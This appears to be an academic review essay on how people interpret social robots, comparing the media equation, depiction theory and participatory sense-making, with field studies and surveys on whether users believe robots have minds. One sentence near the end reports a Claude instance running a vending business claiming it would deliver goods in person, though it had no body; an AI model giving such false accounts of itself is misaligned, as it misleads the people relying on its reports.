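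In *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) reply that the driver is not interacting with his car. He talks and it just sits there, whereas Beth took the glass that Smooth offered and returned its toast. Clark and Fischer think that the driver, if asked, would say he was not literally telling off his car. They also distinguish projecting from interpreting. The driver can project any human trait he likes onto his car, but someone looking at a depiction tries to work out what its makers meant her to see. Finally, they argue that people communicate with individuals and build up shared knowledge with them, which a list of human traits cannot explain.

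The distinction between talking at a car and talking with a robot is fair. A woman who has told her robot about her son for months relies on their earlier conversations, and a driver has nothing like that with his car. Depiction could explain this difference, but so could the processes people use to understand each other. Bigman, Surdel and Ferguson argue in their commentary that people understand robots through these same processes, which already let people keep track of individuals. People also talk to cars, which depict nobody, so the depiction theory can't account for all social behaviour towards machines.

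### Half living, half not

Other commentators think people see robots as a category of their own. When Kahn and colleagues asked participants whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not commit either way. One participant described Robovie as "half living, half not".

Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch support this idea with research on voice assistants, which lack a robot's body. In their studies, children aged six to ten thought a familiar assistant was intelligent and capable of friendship, though children also said such assistants cannot breathe and are not alive. They conclude that children see one thing with a mixture of features rather than a real object plus an imaginary character. Förster and colleagues argue that films and other media give people in general an idea of what robots are before they meet one, so they expect a robot dog to be a different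 kind of thing from a dog.

In their original article, Clark and Fischer argued that no new category is needed because everyone has spent thousands of hours with films, plays, dolls and other depictions. In their reply, they address the objection only indirectly. They criticize commentators who write of "mere depictions" for ignoring the character, which is what people get absorbed in. They also repeat that robot characters are nonstandard, mixing human, animal and other features.

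This answers Förster and colleagues well enough. Kermit the Frog depicts a talking frog rather than a man or an ordinary frog, and a robot can likewise depict a robot character. But this doesn't settle what the children meant. A child who calls a robot half living may be thinking of a lifeless machine and a living character together, or of one thing that is neither lifeless nor living. To tell which, researchers would have to ask about the machine and the character in different words, but Kahn and colleagues used the name "Robovie" in all 40 of their questions.

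### Feelings that lead to action

Blatter and Weber-Guskar (2023), in *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots*, raise a problem for the idea that feelings towards robots are feelings about a fictional character. A frightening film makes people tense up, but they do not run out of the cinema. If feelings towards robots are of the same kind, they should be similarly weak as motives.

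Clark and Fischer had accepted this in a hypothetical example. A woman who sees a forklift driver injure a man's arm rushes to help him. If the forklift hits the robot Asimo instead, she takes her time and tells its owner about the damage. Blatter and Weber-Guskar point out that this is a guess about what people would do, and that reports of what they actually do often differ. Some people have refused to hit a robot or switch it off. Soldiers have risked their lives to save robots they worked with, and have held a funeral for a mine-disposal robot. In another commentary, Eng, Chi and Gray describe an experiment in which people had to switch off a robotic cat, knowing that this would erase its memories and personality. When the cat pleaded with them, people began to bargain with it or apologise.

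Clark and Fischer reply that an emotion is real whether its source is real or fictional, and that people don't always restrain their reactions to fiction either. Clark, for example, sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films on television.

Shouting at a television carries no risk, so this doesn't explain why a soldier would risk his life. Blatter and Weber-Guskar themselves suggest a better defence of the theory, which is that people may keep the machine and the character apart in thought but not in feeling, especially when the robot is physically present. Unlike a cinema audience, a robot's user can also do something for the character. The soldiers are still a difficult case for the depiction theory, because a mine-disposal robot is a tool and its makers did not build it to present a character. The soldiers' attachment to it has more in common with the driver's pleading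 than with an audience's response to a puppet.

### Two accounts of the silence

The social-actors theory describes the woman with the silent robot differently. In this account, the silence is itself a cue. When someone stops answering, we usually ask whether they are still there or whether something is wrong, and she does the same before considering what she is talking to. She starts to think about batteries and plugs only when the robot still doesn't answer and she has no script left to follow.

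On the depiction theory, the breakdown interrupts a scene that she was taking part in. Clark and Fischer give nearly the same example, in which a robot stops moving and its user has to decide whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died. In their reply, they compare this to an actor forgetting a line, which makes the audience notice the actor instead of the character. The woman might continue the scene by telling the robot not to sulk, and then check the plug. Her attention would move from the character to the machine without any change in her beliefs about the robot.

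So both theories can explain why she apologises and why she checks the plug, and neither requires her to think that the robot is upset. They make different predictions about smaller details, such as how she talks about the robot if she telephones her niece while sitting next to it. If she is following the rules of politeness automatically, she should hesitate to call it useless within its hearing, or she may go into another room. If she has stopped playing along, she can say what she likes in front of it, as Beth did.

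The robot's personality should also matter more on the depiction theory, because a script for awkward silences should run the same way whatever the character is like. If the robot's makers have given it a cheerful character that never takes offence, "it's upset" doesn't fit, and she is more likely to say that it has dozed off. A non-player, who has never treated the robot as a character, should check the plug first.

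Distraction might also help distinguish the theories, though imperfectly. If people follow social scripts without thinking, a woman preoccupied with a family quarrel should follow them more readily, because she is thinking less about what she does. Joining in a pretence seems to need some willingness and attention, so distraction might reduce it. However, Clark and Fischer agree with Reeves's commentary that some responses to depictions are automatic, such as the lurch in the stomach when the camera in an IMAX film passes over a mountain ridge. If automatic responses are part of how people take in a depiction, the man who scolded Deechee fits both theories.

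Bartneck objects in his commentary that the depiction theory has too many parts to test easily, and that no experiment had yet shown it to predict better than the media equation. Clark and Fischer reply that it fits the existing data and also covers cases, such as Beth's, that the media equation doesn't. That is true, but the theory allows for people to engage with the character or ignore it at any moment, so it can fit most of what they do. The theory needs to predict when they will switch. Breakdowns are a good way to test such predictions, because researchers can choose when they happen.

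### Speech that nobody wrote

Clark and Fischer compare robots to puppets, actors and dolls, whose words a person either chooses at the time or wrote beforehand. When a robot talks through an LLM, most of its remarks have no such author. *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy* (Carroll, 2023) anticipated this problem, using GPT-3, an early LLM, as its main example. It warned that the abilities of such systems might have only a "tenuous causal connection" to any human authority. Carroll contrasts robots with Chatty Cathy, a talking doll from 1959 that said "I love you" when a child pulled a ring in its back. The ring made it obvious that the doll was playing a recording, and a robot like Smooth has no such cue.

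Clark and Fischer were largely sceptical of predictions about future robots. They observed that nobody could yet have a proper conversation with a computer, fifty years after Herbert Simon predicted that people would do so within twenty, and they listed irony and empathy among the things conversational systems could not handle. Robots that use LLMs now hold open conversations, so the depiction theory can no longer rely on robots being poor at conversation. Clark and Fischer's other argument, which does not depend on what robots can do, is that however humanlike robots become, they will always be artifacts that people have made to depict humanlike agents.

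Many depictions are improvised, so the lack of a script is not in itself a difficulty. An actress playing Snow White at Disneyland, another of Clark and Fischer's examples, makes up her answers to visitors, but she understands the question and decides what Snow White would say. Suppose a companion robot tells the woman that her son sounds selfish. If a writer had scripted the line, she could reasonably wonder what the writer meant by it. If an LLM generated it, the developers may have intended only that the robot should take her side. Clark and Fischer hold that people interpret a depiction by working out what its makers intended, and for a single generated remark there may be little to work out. The comparison still holds for the character as a whole, since the company chose its name, voice and manner.

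The change affects whom people hold responsible less than it affects how they interpret the robot. The customer holds the bakery responsible for its server's insults even though the bakery didn't script them. But the change may also affect how much people blame the robot itself. Franklin and colleagues argue in their commentary that people hold machines responsible for behavior that their makers could not have predicted. They cite a study by Furlough and colleagues in which people who read that a robot was autonomous held it responsible nearly as much as they would a human. They also point out that responsibility is not a fixed amount, so a user can blame the robot without blaming the company any less.

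That is compatible with Clark and Fischer's claim that users look to the people behind the robot, but not with the idea that the character is only a figure through which those people speak. An experiment could test how far users still see the character as such a figure. The robot would make the same hurtful remark to every participant, and the researchers would tell half of them that a writer had scripted it and the other half that an LLM had generated it. If the second group blamed the robot more and were less inclined to ask what the company had meant, the comparison with puppets would have become less convincing for users as well as for theorists.

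## Third view: people work out a robot's meaning in use and with others

The theories so far explain how one person interprets one robot. The third view is that people work out much of what a robot means only once they interact with it, with help from whoever introduces it, owns it or happens to be watching. A researcher who knows only the robot's features, or only one user's ratings, would miss much of that meaning.

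*Affective Robots Need Therapy* (Bucci, Marino and Beschastnikh, 2023) explains what is wrong with relying on ratings. It argues that the emotional meaning of a robot's behaviour depends on the whole interaction and on how the user frames it. Similarly, a dog that wags its tail may be happy or nervous, and it helps to know whether its owner has just come home or has just found a broken lamp. People also use a word like "trust" for different mixtures of sensations, memories and beliefs, so asking them to rate it from 1 to 5 makes about as much sense as asking them to rate "weight lifting". Much of the evidence that people attribute minds to robots consists of such ratings.

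### Participatory sense-making

Work in this tradition draws on De Jaegher and Di Paolo's idea of participatory sense-making, which they define as "the coordination of intentional activity in interaction", through which people arrive at meanings they could not have reached alone. Their example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Both step to the same side, then both step back, so their efforts to get past each other keep them face to face. Neither intended this, so to explain it we have to look at the pattern between them.

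Fantasia, Brinck and Balkenius (2022), in *Making Sense with Social Robots*, propose applying the idea to robots. Research on computers as social actors has mostly asked which features make a machine seem social to people. Fantasia and colleagues think this leaves out how people coordinate, misunderstand each other and repair misunderstandings from moment to moment. They imagine a robot helping an old woman home from the supermarket. At a crossing, a car is approaching fast, and she can take only small steps. The robot leans forward to judge the car's speed and whether the driver has seen them. Meanwhile, the driver tries to guess whether they will cross, and what happens next depends on all three.

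Fantasia and colleagues want researchers to treat the robot as a participant of equal standing, and they expect people and robots to adapt to each other. But the crossing is an invented scene, and they admit that popular robots such as Nao and Pepper could not be programmed to interact like this. It is also unclear whether a robot can take part in sense-making at all, because the theory began with living things, which have something at stake because they must keep themselves going. Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, hope that robots will eventually qualify, perhaps by acquiring something like habits, but accept that meaning-making with present robots is largely one-sided. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that people make the meaning, during the interaction and with each other.

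### Social, but not as with a person

As Zebrowski and McGraw explain, Seibt and colleagues argue that people sometimes perceive and respond to social abilities that a robot really has, which are not human ones. They call this sociomorphing. On their view, someone can therefore behave socially towards a robot without imagining human abilities in it. Their example is that a person can undress in front of a dog and feel no shame. She has adjusted to the kind of company a dog is, without mistaking it for a person or pretending that it is one.

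This could also describe Beth, the woman who returned the robot Smooth's toast and then turned to her friend and spoke Danish. Perhaps she treated Smooth as something one can toast and then ignore, rather than following a script or playing along with a character.

Sociomorphing affects what designers think they are making. In *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, Fischer, Seibt and colleagues argue that social robotics produces interactions rather than robots. They say that a full description of a greeting needs three perspectives: what I take myself to be doing, what you take me to be doing, and what counts as a greeting under the norms of our society. A user questionnaire covers only what users take themselves to be doing.

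Sociomorphing fits only cases in which the robot really has the ability that a person responds to, but people also respond to abilities that a robot lacks.

### Trash barrels in a New York square

In autumn 2022, Bu, Fischer and Ju put two moving rubbish barrels in Astor Place, Manhattan, without signs to explain them (*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, 2025). They were ordinary barrels, a grey one for landfill and a blue one for recycling, on motorised bases made from old hoverboards. They had a camera on the rim but no face or speech, and two hidden researchers steered them by joystick. The team identified 274 interactions in video the barrels recorded over ten hours in the square, and interviewed 65 individuals or groups.

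In one scene, a girl held up her rubbish to a barrel and asked whether she could throw it in. Her friend made fun of her for being scared of a moving trashcan, and she tossed the rubbish in. The barrel was slow to react, then shook a little as it got ready to leave. "No?" she asked. Bu and colleagues think she took the delay for a refusal, though it was only a technical problem. Other people asked a barrel a question and took its wobble for a yes, when it was rolling over bumpy ground. The operators could not see or hear through the barrels' cameras and microphones in real time, and sometimes had not noticed that anyone was asking. In such cases, people took a movement as an answer because it came just after their question, though nobody had meant it as one.

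People interpreted robotic benches at a university library in a similar way. In *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026), a bench moved as a visitor approached the entrance, and the visitor described it as "moving away so we could get in."

Strangers in the square also taught each other what the barrels were. When one barrel got stuck and the other bumped it free, a girl asked if they were fighting. A woman who had used the barrels before remarked that it was a trashcan. She asked it if she could put her trash in. It rolled towards her, and she said, "Is that a yes?" It came closer, and she announced that it was. On her earlier visit she had not waited for an answer, so Bu and colleagues believe she was acting out each step for the girl, although the two never spoke directly.

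Many people wanted to know who had put the barrels there and whether they were a joke, an art project or something the city was planning. A French couple assumed it was a prank and played along. Fourteen people raised privacy concerns about the cameras. One man asked passers-by who was doing this, and after one of them said "I love them", he pulled a barrel to the ground. Bu and colleagues assume that he associated the barrel with surveillance.

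They conclude that people usually work out why a robot is there before they work out what it is doing. The study shows that people care why the robot is there, but it is weaker evidence that they work this out first. The interviews took place after the interactions, and the girl with the rubbish used the barrel without asking who owned it. The interviewees were also mostly people who liked the barrels, since those who didn't tended to leave or refuse. Nearly everyone was meeting the barrels for the first time, so the study can't show whether the owner of a companion robot still wonders who is behind it after a year.

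### The same nod from a different owner

A robot's movements do carry some meaning of their own. In a survey for *Communicative Efficiency of Single vs. Multi-Axis Robot Neck Motion* (2026), seventeen people from Europe, Asia and the Americas judged 84 neck movements. They read a vertical nod as agreement 71% of the time and a side-to-side shake as disagreement 63% of the time. They never read the nod as disagreement or the shake as agreement. A display can also help people understand a robot. In *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026), older people found a wordless companion robot much harder to understand without its display, a difference of 1.18 standard deviations.

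But a group can know that a nod means yes without knowing whose side the robot is on. *A Robot Among People* (Pham, Dörrenbächer and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments with a small robot that sits on a whiteboard while a group works on a task. It doesn't look human, and it can only nod, shake its head and follow people with its gaze. In one experiment, the researchers kept its behaviour identical and varied who owned it: an outside body, a group member who was speaking, the participant, or the group as a whole. Depending on the owner, participants could see the robot as being on their side, not belonging, being there for everyone to use, speaking for the whole group, or quietly getting in the way. Ownership also affected whether they took its gestures as ordinary participation or as an attempt to influence the group.

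This is the most direct evidence for the view, because the robot did the same thing each time. However, Pham and colleagues do not report the number of participants or the size of the differences, so it is hard to say how much ownership mattered compared with the gestures themselves.

Ownership may not matter in every setting. *Exploring the Role of Sociability, Ownership, and Affinity for Technology* asked people online to imagine a grocery-shopping robot that was either private or public. Its main reported results concern the robot's sociability and how much people like technology, not who owned the robot. One possible reason is that a person who imagines shopping with a robot has no group in which the robot could take sides. The study also measured acceptance, and two people can be equally willing to use a robot while disagreeing about what it is trying to do.

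### A seal in a dialysis unit

In hospitals and care homes, the people around a robot include staff with different jobs. Ahlin and Mann (2025), in *Ambiguous animals, ambivalent carers and arbitrary care collectives*, describe what happened when a Paro, the furry robot seal, came to a dialysis unit in Austria. Mann spent 29 days there observing daily routines, interviewed five staff members and eight patients, and returned in 2022 for follow-up interviews. She had come to study patients' quality of life and became interested in the seal while she was there.

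The unit's psychologist wanted a Paro after seeing one from a nearby nursing home. The unit couldn't afford it, so she persuaded a drug company to pay by saying it might help patients keep to their medication. She named it Stella after the sponsor. Nobody on the staff reported any training in how to use it. The psychologist talked to Stella as if it were alive. A senior kidney doctor, carrying it down the corridor in her white coat, asked if Mann wanted to take a picture. Some nurses cooed over it, and one mistook its charger for a pacifier. The head nurse couldn't stand it and said she had an "ethical-moral issue" with an artificial animal that imitated human feelings. When the psychologist asked her to offer Stella to patients, she offered it to one as a joke, and the patient joked back.

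Ahlin and Mann explain the differences partly by what each profession does. Nurses comfort patients through presence and touch, so a cuddly robot competes with them. The psychologist saw patients for an hour at a time in her office, and a robot seal that kept them company during dialysis supplemented her work. Nurses also had to test a patient for resistant bacteria and disinfect the fur before the patient could hold the robot. But this doesn't explain everything, because the nurses also disagreed with each other.

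Only one patient took to Stella, the robot seal. Frau Hermann, as Ahlin and Mann call her, was 75, could barely walk, and often saw nobody on the days between treatments. She brushed the seal's fur during dialysis, and said that it recognised her and that she had fallen in love with its eyes. Ahlin and Mann say she fully understood that it was a machine. Then she told the staff that she didn't want it any more because she was embarrassed. A nurse said she could understand the embarrassment, because the other patients had been shaking their heads.

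Speaking from memory five years later, the doctor gave Mann another reason for the refusal: Frau Hermann had found a boyfriend, who told her she wasn't a baby any more. But the doctor placed the boyfriend in the autumn, and the staff had discussed the refusal in March, so the other patients' disapproval is the better-documented cause. Ahlin and Mann use the term "arbitrary care collective" for a group that includes people like these patients, who are neither carers nor family and are in the room only because the hospital gave them beds there.

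Neither the seal nor Frau Hermann's knowledge of it had changed, so it would be hard to explain her decision by the robot's features or by ratings she gave while brushing it. Other people can also make it easier to engage with a robot. Tech Briefs' *People, Not Design Features, Make a Robot Social* shows owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo celebrating one dog's birthday at a Tokyo café that hosts their weekly meet-ups. Someone embarrassed to talk to her robot in a hospital ward might not be embarrassed there.

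### Working out the silence

On this view, the woman whose companion robot has stopped answering may not yet have interpreted its silence. She says "Are you still there?" and watches. If the robot happens to start again at that moment, she may take this as a reply, as people did with the wobbling barrels. If it stays silent for a few more seconds, she may feel that it has refused her, though the cause may be a slow connection.

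Her niece's answer on the telephone then helps give the silence its meaning. If the niece laughs and says the robot sulks with her too, they may keep calling it sulking without having decided whether robots can sulk. If the niece asks about the wifi, the woman may feel foolish for having apologised to the robot.

It also matters whose robot it is. If the niece bought it and set it up, the silence is something for the niece to fix. If the local authority lent it and welfare workers can receive its recordings, a silence in the middle of a family quarrel might make the woman wonder who is listening. She could wonder this without attributing a mind to the robot, because her worry is about the people who may be listening through it.

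### Description and prediction

The main objection to these accounts is that they describe cases well but predict little, because almost any outcome fits if a robot's meaning depends on the whole situation. If Frau Hermann had kept the seal despite the head-shaking, the same account could have explained this by the staff's encouragement. The other theories also allow for context. Someone who explains a robot by its beliefs and desires will use whatever she hears about its purpose, and someone who treats it as a depiction may think about the company that made it.

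One reply is that researchers can measure what happens between participants. Zebrowski and McGraw describe an experiment by Reed and colleagues in which people moved a handle to bring a mark onto a target, either alone or with their handle linked to a partner's. Pairs were faster, even though they pushed against each other and many thought their partner was in the way. In another experiment, by Auvray and colleagues, two people moved along a line on a computer and felt a touch whenever they met each other, a fixed object or a decoy that followed the other person's movements. They had to click when they thought they had met a living person. They found each other more often than not, because when they met, both felt the touch and turned back, which brought them together again. Both experiments paired people with people, so the results support participatory sense-making in general but leave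 open whether a robot could be one of the partners.

A better reply is that fieldwork suggests testable predictions. If Ahlin and Mann are right about professions, staff in other hospitals whose work includes keeping patients company should also resist a companion robot more than their colleagues do. Some findings on context already go beyond single cases. Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, notes earlier research in which people favoured robots on their own team over robots on another, though less strongly than they favoured human teammates. Mollen, van der Putten and Darling (2023), in *Bonding with a Couchsurfing Robot*, found that hosts who took an abstract robot called BlockBot on trips attributed more of a mind and identity to it than other hosts did. The trips may have caused this, or hosts who already saw it that way may have been more inclined to take it along.

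This view predicts that people will interpret the same behaviour differently when the robot's introduction, owner or bystanders change. To test this, an experiment could have every participant talk to the same robot, which would fall silent at the same point for half a minute with its lights on. They would all first read the same correct explanation of why such robots pause. Another person in the room, working for the researchers, would either wait respectfully for the robot to answer or roll her eyes at it.

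The bystander is a better test than the owner, because an owner's purposes also indicate what the robot is for, and the intentional stance already allows for that. The bystander's eye-rolling gives the participant no new information about the robot. If it still changed whether she waited, apologised or reached to unplug the robot, other people would be influencing her by more than the information they provide. If the two groups behaved alike, the robot's features and her own habits would probably explain most of what she does, and the third view would add little to an account of a woman alone with her robot.

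## Do people believe in the minds they describe?

Suppose the woman with the silent robot tells her niece, "The robot is sad." She could say this under any of the three views, and her words alone don't show whether she believes it.

### Four meanings of "the robot is sad"

She may mean it literally, and believe that the robot feels sad much as her niece sometimes does.

The woman who calls the robot sad may be using shorthand. When an engineer says that the humanoid robot Nao "believes this is an apple", he may only mean that its object-recognition software has output "apple" rather than "banana". The woman knows less about software, but she could still mean that the robot is in whatever state makes it hang its head and answer slowly. Or she may have no state in mind and call it sad because this helps her guess what it will do next.

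A person who says a robot has feelings may be talking about a character. People who say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street mean that he lives there in the stories, and Clark and Fischer's depiction theory treats a robot's feelings similarly.

Or she may be undecided. Saying "I don't know" doesn't always mean this, because people sometimes say it out of caution when they are privately sure.

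She can also mean some descriptions of the robot literally and others not. For example, she might believe that it remembers her son's name but use "sad" only as shorthand.

### Attributing a mind and believing in it

In a 2019 paper, Thellman and Ziemke argued that researchers should ask separately what mental states people attribute to robots and whether people think those states are real. In their example, Donald Duck chases two chipmunks who are stealing his popcorn, and viewers explain the chase by his anger although they know he has no mental states. Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that believing in a robot's mind affects how well people predict its behaviour.

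Datteri doubts that the two questions can be separated. He argues that attributing a mental state to a robot must itself be a belief, because it doesn't require saying or doing anything. People can attribute beliefs silently, and a person who thinks a robot wants to kill him may run away or stand still. *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026) summarises the definition by saying that attributing a mental state to a robot means believing that the robot has it. People can say things they don't mean literally, but it is hard to see how anyone could believe something non-literally. On this analysis, a woman who attributes sadness to her robot is already committed to its sadness being real.

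Datteri deals with the other cases by separating belief from acceptance. A mathematician can accept a premise, treating it as true to see what follows, without believing it. Belief without acceptance is also possible, as when a man sees a dog in his living room but goes to hospital because his doctor has convinced him that he is hallucinating. Someone who calls her robot sad only to predict its behaviour accepts that it is sad but doesn't believe it, so in Datteri's terms she hasn't attributed sadness to it.

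This dispute is partly about the word "attribution", which researchers could go on using in the looser sense. But it also affects how much the evidence for the first view proves. When people explain a robot's behaviour by its reasons, they show that they find such explanations natural, but not that they believe them.

Datteri's definition also makes belief look more clear-cut than it may be. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) discusses people with Capgras delusion, who insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative but don't work out what follows from this. The philosopher Andy Egan suggests that such a delusion lies partway between belief and imagination. An owner's conviction that her robot is sad could be similar if she comforts it in the evening and shuts it in a cupboard the next morning without concern. There would then be no sharp boundaries between the four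 meanings.

### Asking people directly

Thellman and colleagues tried to measure these beliefs in a pilot survey of 66 Swedish speakers. Participants could agree that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, agree that today's robots lack genuine ones, or say they didn't know. They then answered the same question about what robots, including future ones, can have in principle.

| Position chosen | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
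|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and intentions are real or possible | 3 (5%) | 12 (18%) |
| Don't know | 16 (24%) | 20 (30%) |
| No thoughts or intentions | 47 (71%) | 34 (52%) |

A yes-or-no question would have forced a quarter of these people to take a position on today's robots that they didn't hold.

Participants next considered fifteen claims about thinking, such as that bacteria can think or that thinking requires a nervous system. When the researchers then repeated the question about robots in principle, 60 of the 66 gave the same answer. Thellman and colleagues suggest that these views are more like beliefs than acceptances, because people revise assumptions more readily than beliefs. This evidence is weak because participants had answered the same question a few minutes earlier and may have wanted to be consistent, and the fifteen claims gave them no new facts about robots.

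We also can't learn much from the survey about owners of companion robots. Half the participants were 27 or younger, about two-thirds had little or no experience with robots and AI, and they were judging robots in general. The researchers chose to ask about thoughts and intentions but not about feelings such as sadness. Participants had no way to say that they were using a robot's "thoughts" as shorthand or describing a character. Anyone who meant that would probably have chosen "lack genuine thoughts and intentions", as would people who never describe robots in mental terms. The few who said that robots think tended to add that it depends on how one defines thinking.

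### Questionnaires and ordinary talk

Most questionnaires reveal less than this survey did. Someone who picks the mental description in an iCub picture story might have any of the four meanings in mind. The available answers also affect what people say about a robot. Thellman and Ziemke describe a result from Fiala, Arico and Nichols's work in *You, Robot*: when respondents could say either that a robot "identified" the location of a box or that it "knew" the location, they preferred "identified", which doesn't attribute a mental state. They wouldn't have that option on a scale for rating only how much the robot knew.

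*The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) identifies another gap in the questionnaires. They ask only about the robot's beliefs and desires, but the intentional stance also assumes that the robot acts rationally. Someone may think that her robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and knows that the docking station is in the kitchen, yet expect it to set off in the wrong direction because robots do silly things. Her answers would look the same as those of an owner who expects it to head for the kitchen and clears a path. The questionnaires therefore can't show whether the mental description guides what people expect the robot to do, which is what would make the description a useful shorthand.

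Researchers can avoid suggesting answers by listening to how people talk about robots unprompted, but people also speak figuratively. Thellman and Ziemke cite work by Fussell and colleagues to show that a person may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then, when asked, deny that it has a mind. The description may not have been literal, or the denial may be less sincere than the description, because people have heard that robots don't have minds.

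Fiala and colleagues favour a dual-process account, in which people attribute mental states to robots through the same two kinds of thinking they use for other people. Psychologists usually describe one as fast and intuitive and the other as slow and deliberate. The fast process might lead the woman to say "it's sad", and the slow one to say "robots don't have feelings". If so, neither remark reflects what she really believes more than the other does.

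How quickly people describe a robot as having a mind doesn't show whether they believe it has one. Fussell and colleagues point out that people can judge a metaphor such as "my surgeon is a butcher" as quickly as the literal statement "John is a butcher". The fast mental descriptions in Spatola and colleagues' iCub experiments could therefore have been metaphors.

### When a robot says the cake is delicious

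Researchers can also study belief through the claims that conversational robots make about themselves. If a robot says a cake is delicious, a listener may doubt that it has any opinion about cake. Earlier work found that people are less willing to talk to a robot that expresses opinions they can't attribute to it.

Sakamoto, Uchida and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing subjective opinion attribution to conversational robots*, looked for what makes such opinions credible. They divided 389 people in Japan into four groups of 96 to 98 and showed each group a video, about seven seconds long, of a robot saying, "Hello. Nice to meet you." Two groups saw Geminoid F, an android that closely resembles a woman, and two saw Sota, a small and obviously mechanical robot. For each robot, the researchers told one group that it ran on AI and the other that a person operated it remotely.

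Participants then rated how well the robot could understand 90 things, such as "the enjoyment of food", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very well). They also rated their own understanding of the same things and the extent to which the robot had each of the five senses.

In all four groups, people who thought the robot had more of the senses also thought it understood more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the perceived senses of smell, taste and touch went with a rise of 0.31 to 0.43 in the measure of understanding, and the same increase for sight and hearing went with a rise of 0.22 to 0.40. The researchers transformed the scores in two of the groups, so these figures are not strictly comparable. How well people thought they understood these matters themselves made no reliable difference, although there was a hint of an effect for the small AI robot.

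One explanation is that people check a robot's opinions against what its body can sense. This seems to hold even when they know that the robot is operated by a person, who can presumably taste food. But the study found only correlations, and people who readily attribute senses to a robot may readily attribute other abilities to it too. Participants also never heard the robot give an opinion, and thinking that a robot understands the enjoyment of food is different from believing that it enjoys food.

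Sakamoto and colleagues mention another finding that complicates this explanation. People find a robot's remarks about food more credible when it pretends to eat. Some viewers may have assumed that the robot could taste, although pretending to eat is no evidence of that. But the pretending also makes the robot more convincing as a character who is enjoying a meal, so people may rate a remark as credible because it suits the character, without literally believing it.

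### Why people may be unable to say what they mean

All these methods assume that people know how they think of a robot and can report it. *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult* (Rueben, 2023) gives reasons to doubt this. A participant may not have thought about the matter until an interviewer asks, so her answer may depend on how hard she tries. She also has to remember what she was thinking during her conversation with the robot. She may not know whether the question is about the machine or the character, or she may think she is meant to keep playing along.

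Robots are also confusing because people see some agency in them but little experience, whereas animals usually have both and lifeless objects have neither. In conversation, the user has to answer quickly, so she has little time to reflect on what she is talking to. Rueben adds that even theorists who study the question disagree, so we should expect other people's accounts to be vague or contradictory.

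Rueben offers arguments here but no new data. One piece of evidence is that children struggled to answer when Kahn and colleagues interviewed them about the robot Robovie. Rueben suggests that they were treating Robovie as a depiction and couldn't put this into words, but children who had not decided what Robovie was would have struggled too. The Swedish participants were mostly confident, typically rating their certainty about 4 out of 5, but they had an easier task. They only had to give an opinion about robots, rather than describe what they had been thinking while they talked to one.

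### Behaviour and the brain

If people can't report how they see a robot, researchers need measures that don't depend on self-report. In *A neurocognitive view on the depiction of social robots*, Hortensius and Wiese (2023) argue for brain imaging and indirect behavioural tests. They point out that a participant who says a robot looks happy may only be naming its expression. She may not think the robot is happy, or be using the mental processes she uses to recognise happiness in a friend.

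Behavioural tests can show whether people use a robot's supposed beliefs to predict what it will do. Thellman and Ziemke recommend the false-belief task from child psychology. While the robot is away, someone moves an object, and the participant predicts where the robot will look for it. To answer correctly, she must keep track of the robot's mistaken belief about where the object is. But she could do the same for a cartoon character like Donald Duck, so the task shows whether attributing beliefs to the robot is useful, not whether she thinks it really has them.

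Other experiments measure reactions that people don't deliberately control, such as whether their attention follows a robot's gaze. Datteri describes a study by Wiese and colleagues in which a robot's gaze had a stronger effect when the researchers had encouraged participants to see a mind behind it. They sometimes did this by telling participants that a person controlled the robot. A participant who believes that is thinking of a human mind, so we learn little from her reaction about whether she thinks the robot has a mind of its own.

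Brain imaging can show how similarly people process robots and humans. In 2012, Chaminade and colleagues scanned people playing rock-paper-scissors against a human, a small humanoid robot and a random number generator. Two areas involved in thinking about other minds, the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, responded only to the human. Hortensius and Wiese see a similar pattern in the wider literature, where brain activity is similar when people perceive robots and humans, but not when they reason about their minds. Regions that respond to objects are also active when people look at robots.

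These results count against the idea that people treat robots' minds just as they treat human minds, but they can't show what a particular person believes. Hortensius and Wiese warn that similar activity can come from different mechanisms. People also think about characters' minds when absorbed in a novel, without believing the characters are real. Datteri objects that researchers inferred participants' attitudes from the instructions and the opponent on the screen, without checking what participants attributed to that opponent.

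The indirect measures also disagree with the direct ones. Hortensius and Wiese cite a 2022 study by Li and colleagues in which implicit and explicit measures of mind perception did not correlate. They take this to mean that one person can see a robot as both an object and a social being at the same time. But one of the measures may be unreliable, or the two may measure different things. Until researchers know which explanation is right, they should not assume that brain scans or reaction times show what people believe more accurately than questionnaires do.

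### Whether the belief would be correct

Whether an owner believes her robot has a mind is a separate question from whether she is right. Shevlin distinguishes three frameworks for the second question. They concern LLMs, mostly in chatbots, so they apply to a robot only to the extent that an LLM produces its speech.

On the "mindless machines" view, LLMs have no mental states and people should not describe them as if they did. On the "mere roleplayers" view, describing LLMs as having mental states is false but useful, as it is with fictional characters. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, LLMs may have something like beliefs and desires, though perhaps little else. Shevlin thinks this is plausible because beliefs and desires are "shallow" states, which we attribute from stable patterns of behaviour. Pain and emotion, by contrast, are "deep" states that probably depend on particular mechanisms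 in the body and brain.

On the third view, a user can be right about one mental state and wrong about another. The woman may be right that her robot believes her son visited on Sunday but wrong that it is sad. Someone who denies that the robot has any mental states would then be wrong about the belief. Many of the Swedish participants who denied that robots think said this was because robots are programmed. Shevlin replies to such arguments that a complete description of the algorithm doesn't rule out a psychological one, since scientists also describe human brains at several levels.

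A robot's statements about itself are poor evidence of whether it has a mind. A model trained on human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any. In one experiment, an instance of Anthropic's model Claude running an office vending business said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie, although it had no body.

Shevlin calls a user's attribution of a mind "unironic" if the user means it literally and would sincerely endorse it on reflection. Taking risks because of the belief is a further sign, since few people would do so for a character in a game. For example, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was conscious and sought a lawyer for it, and Google dismissed him.

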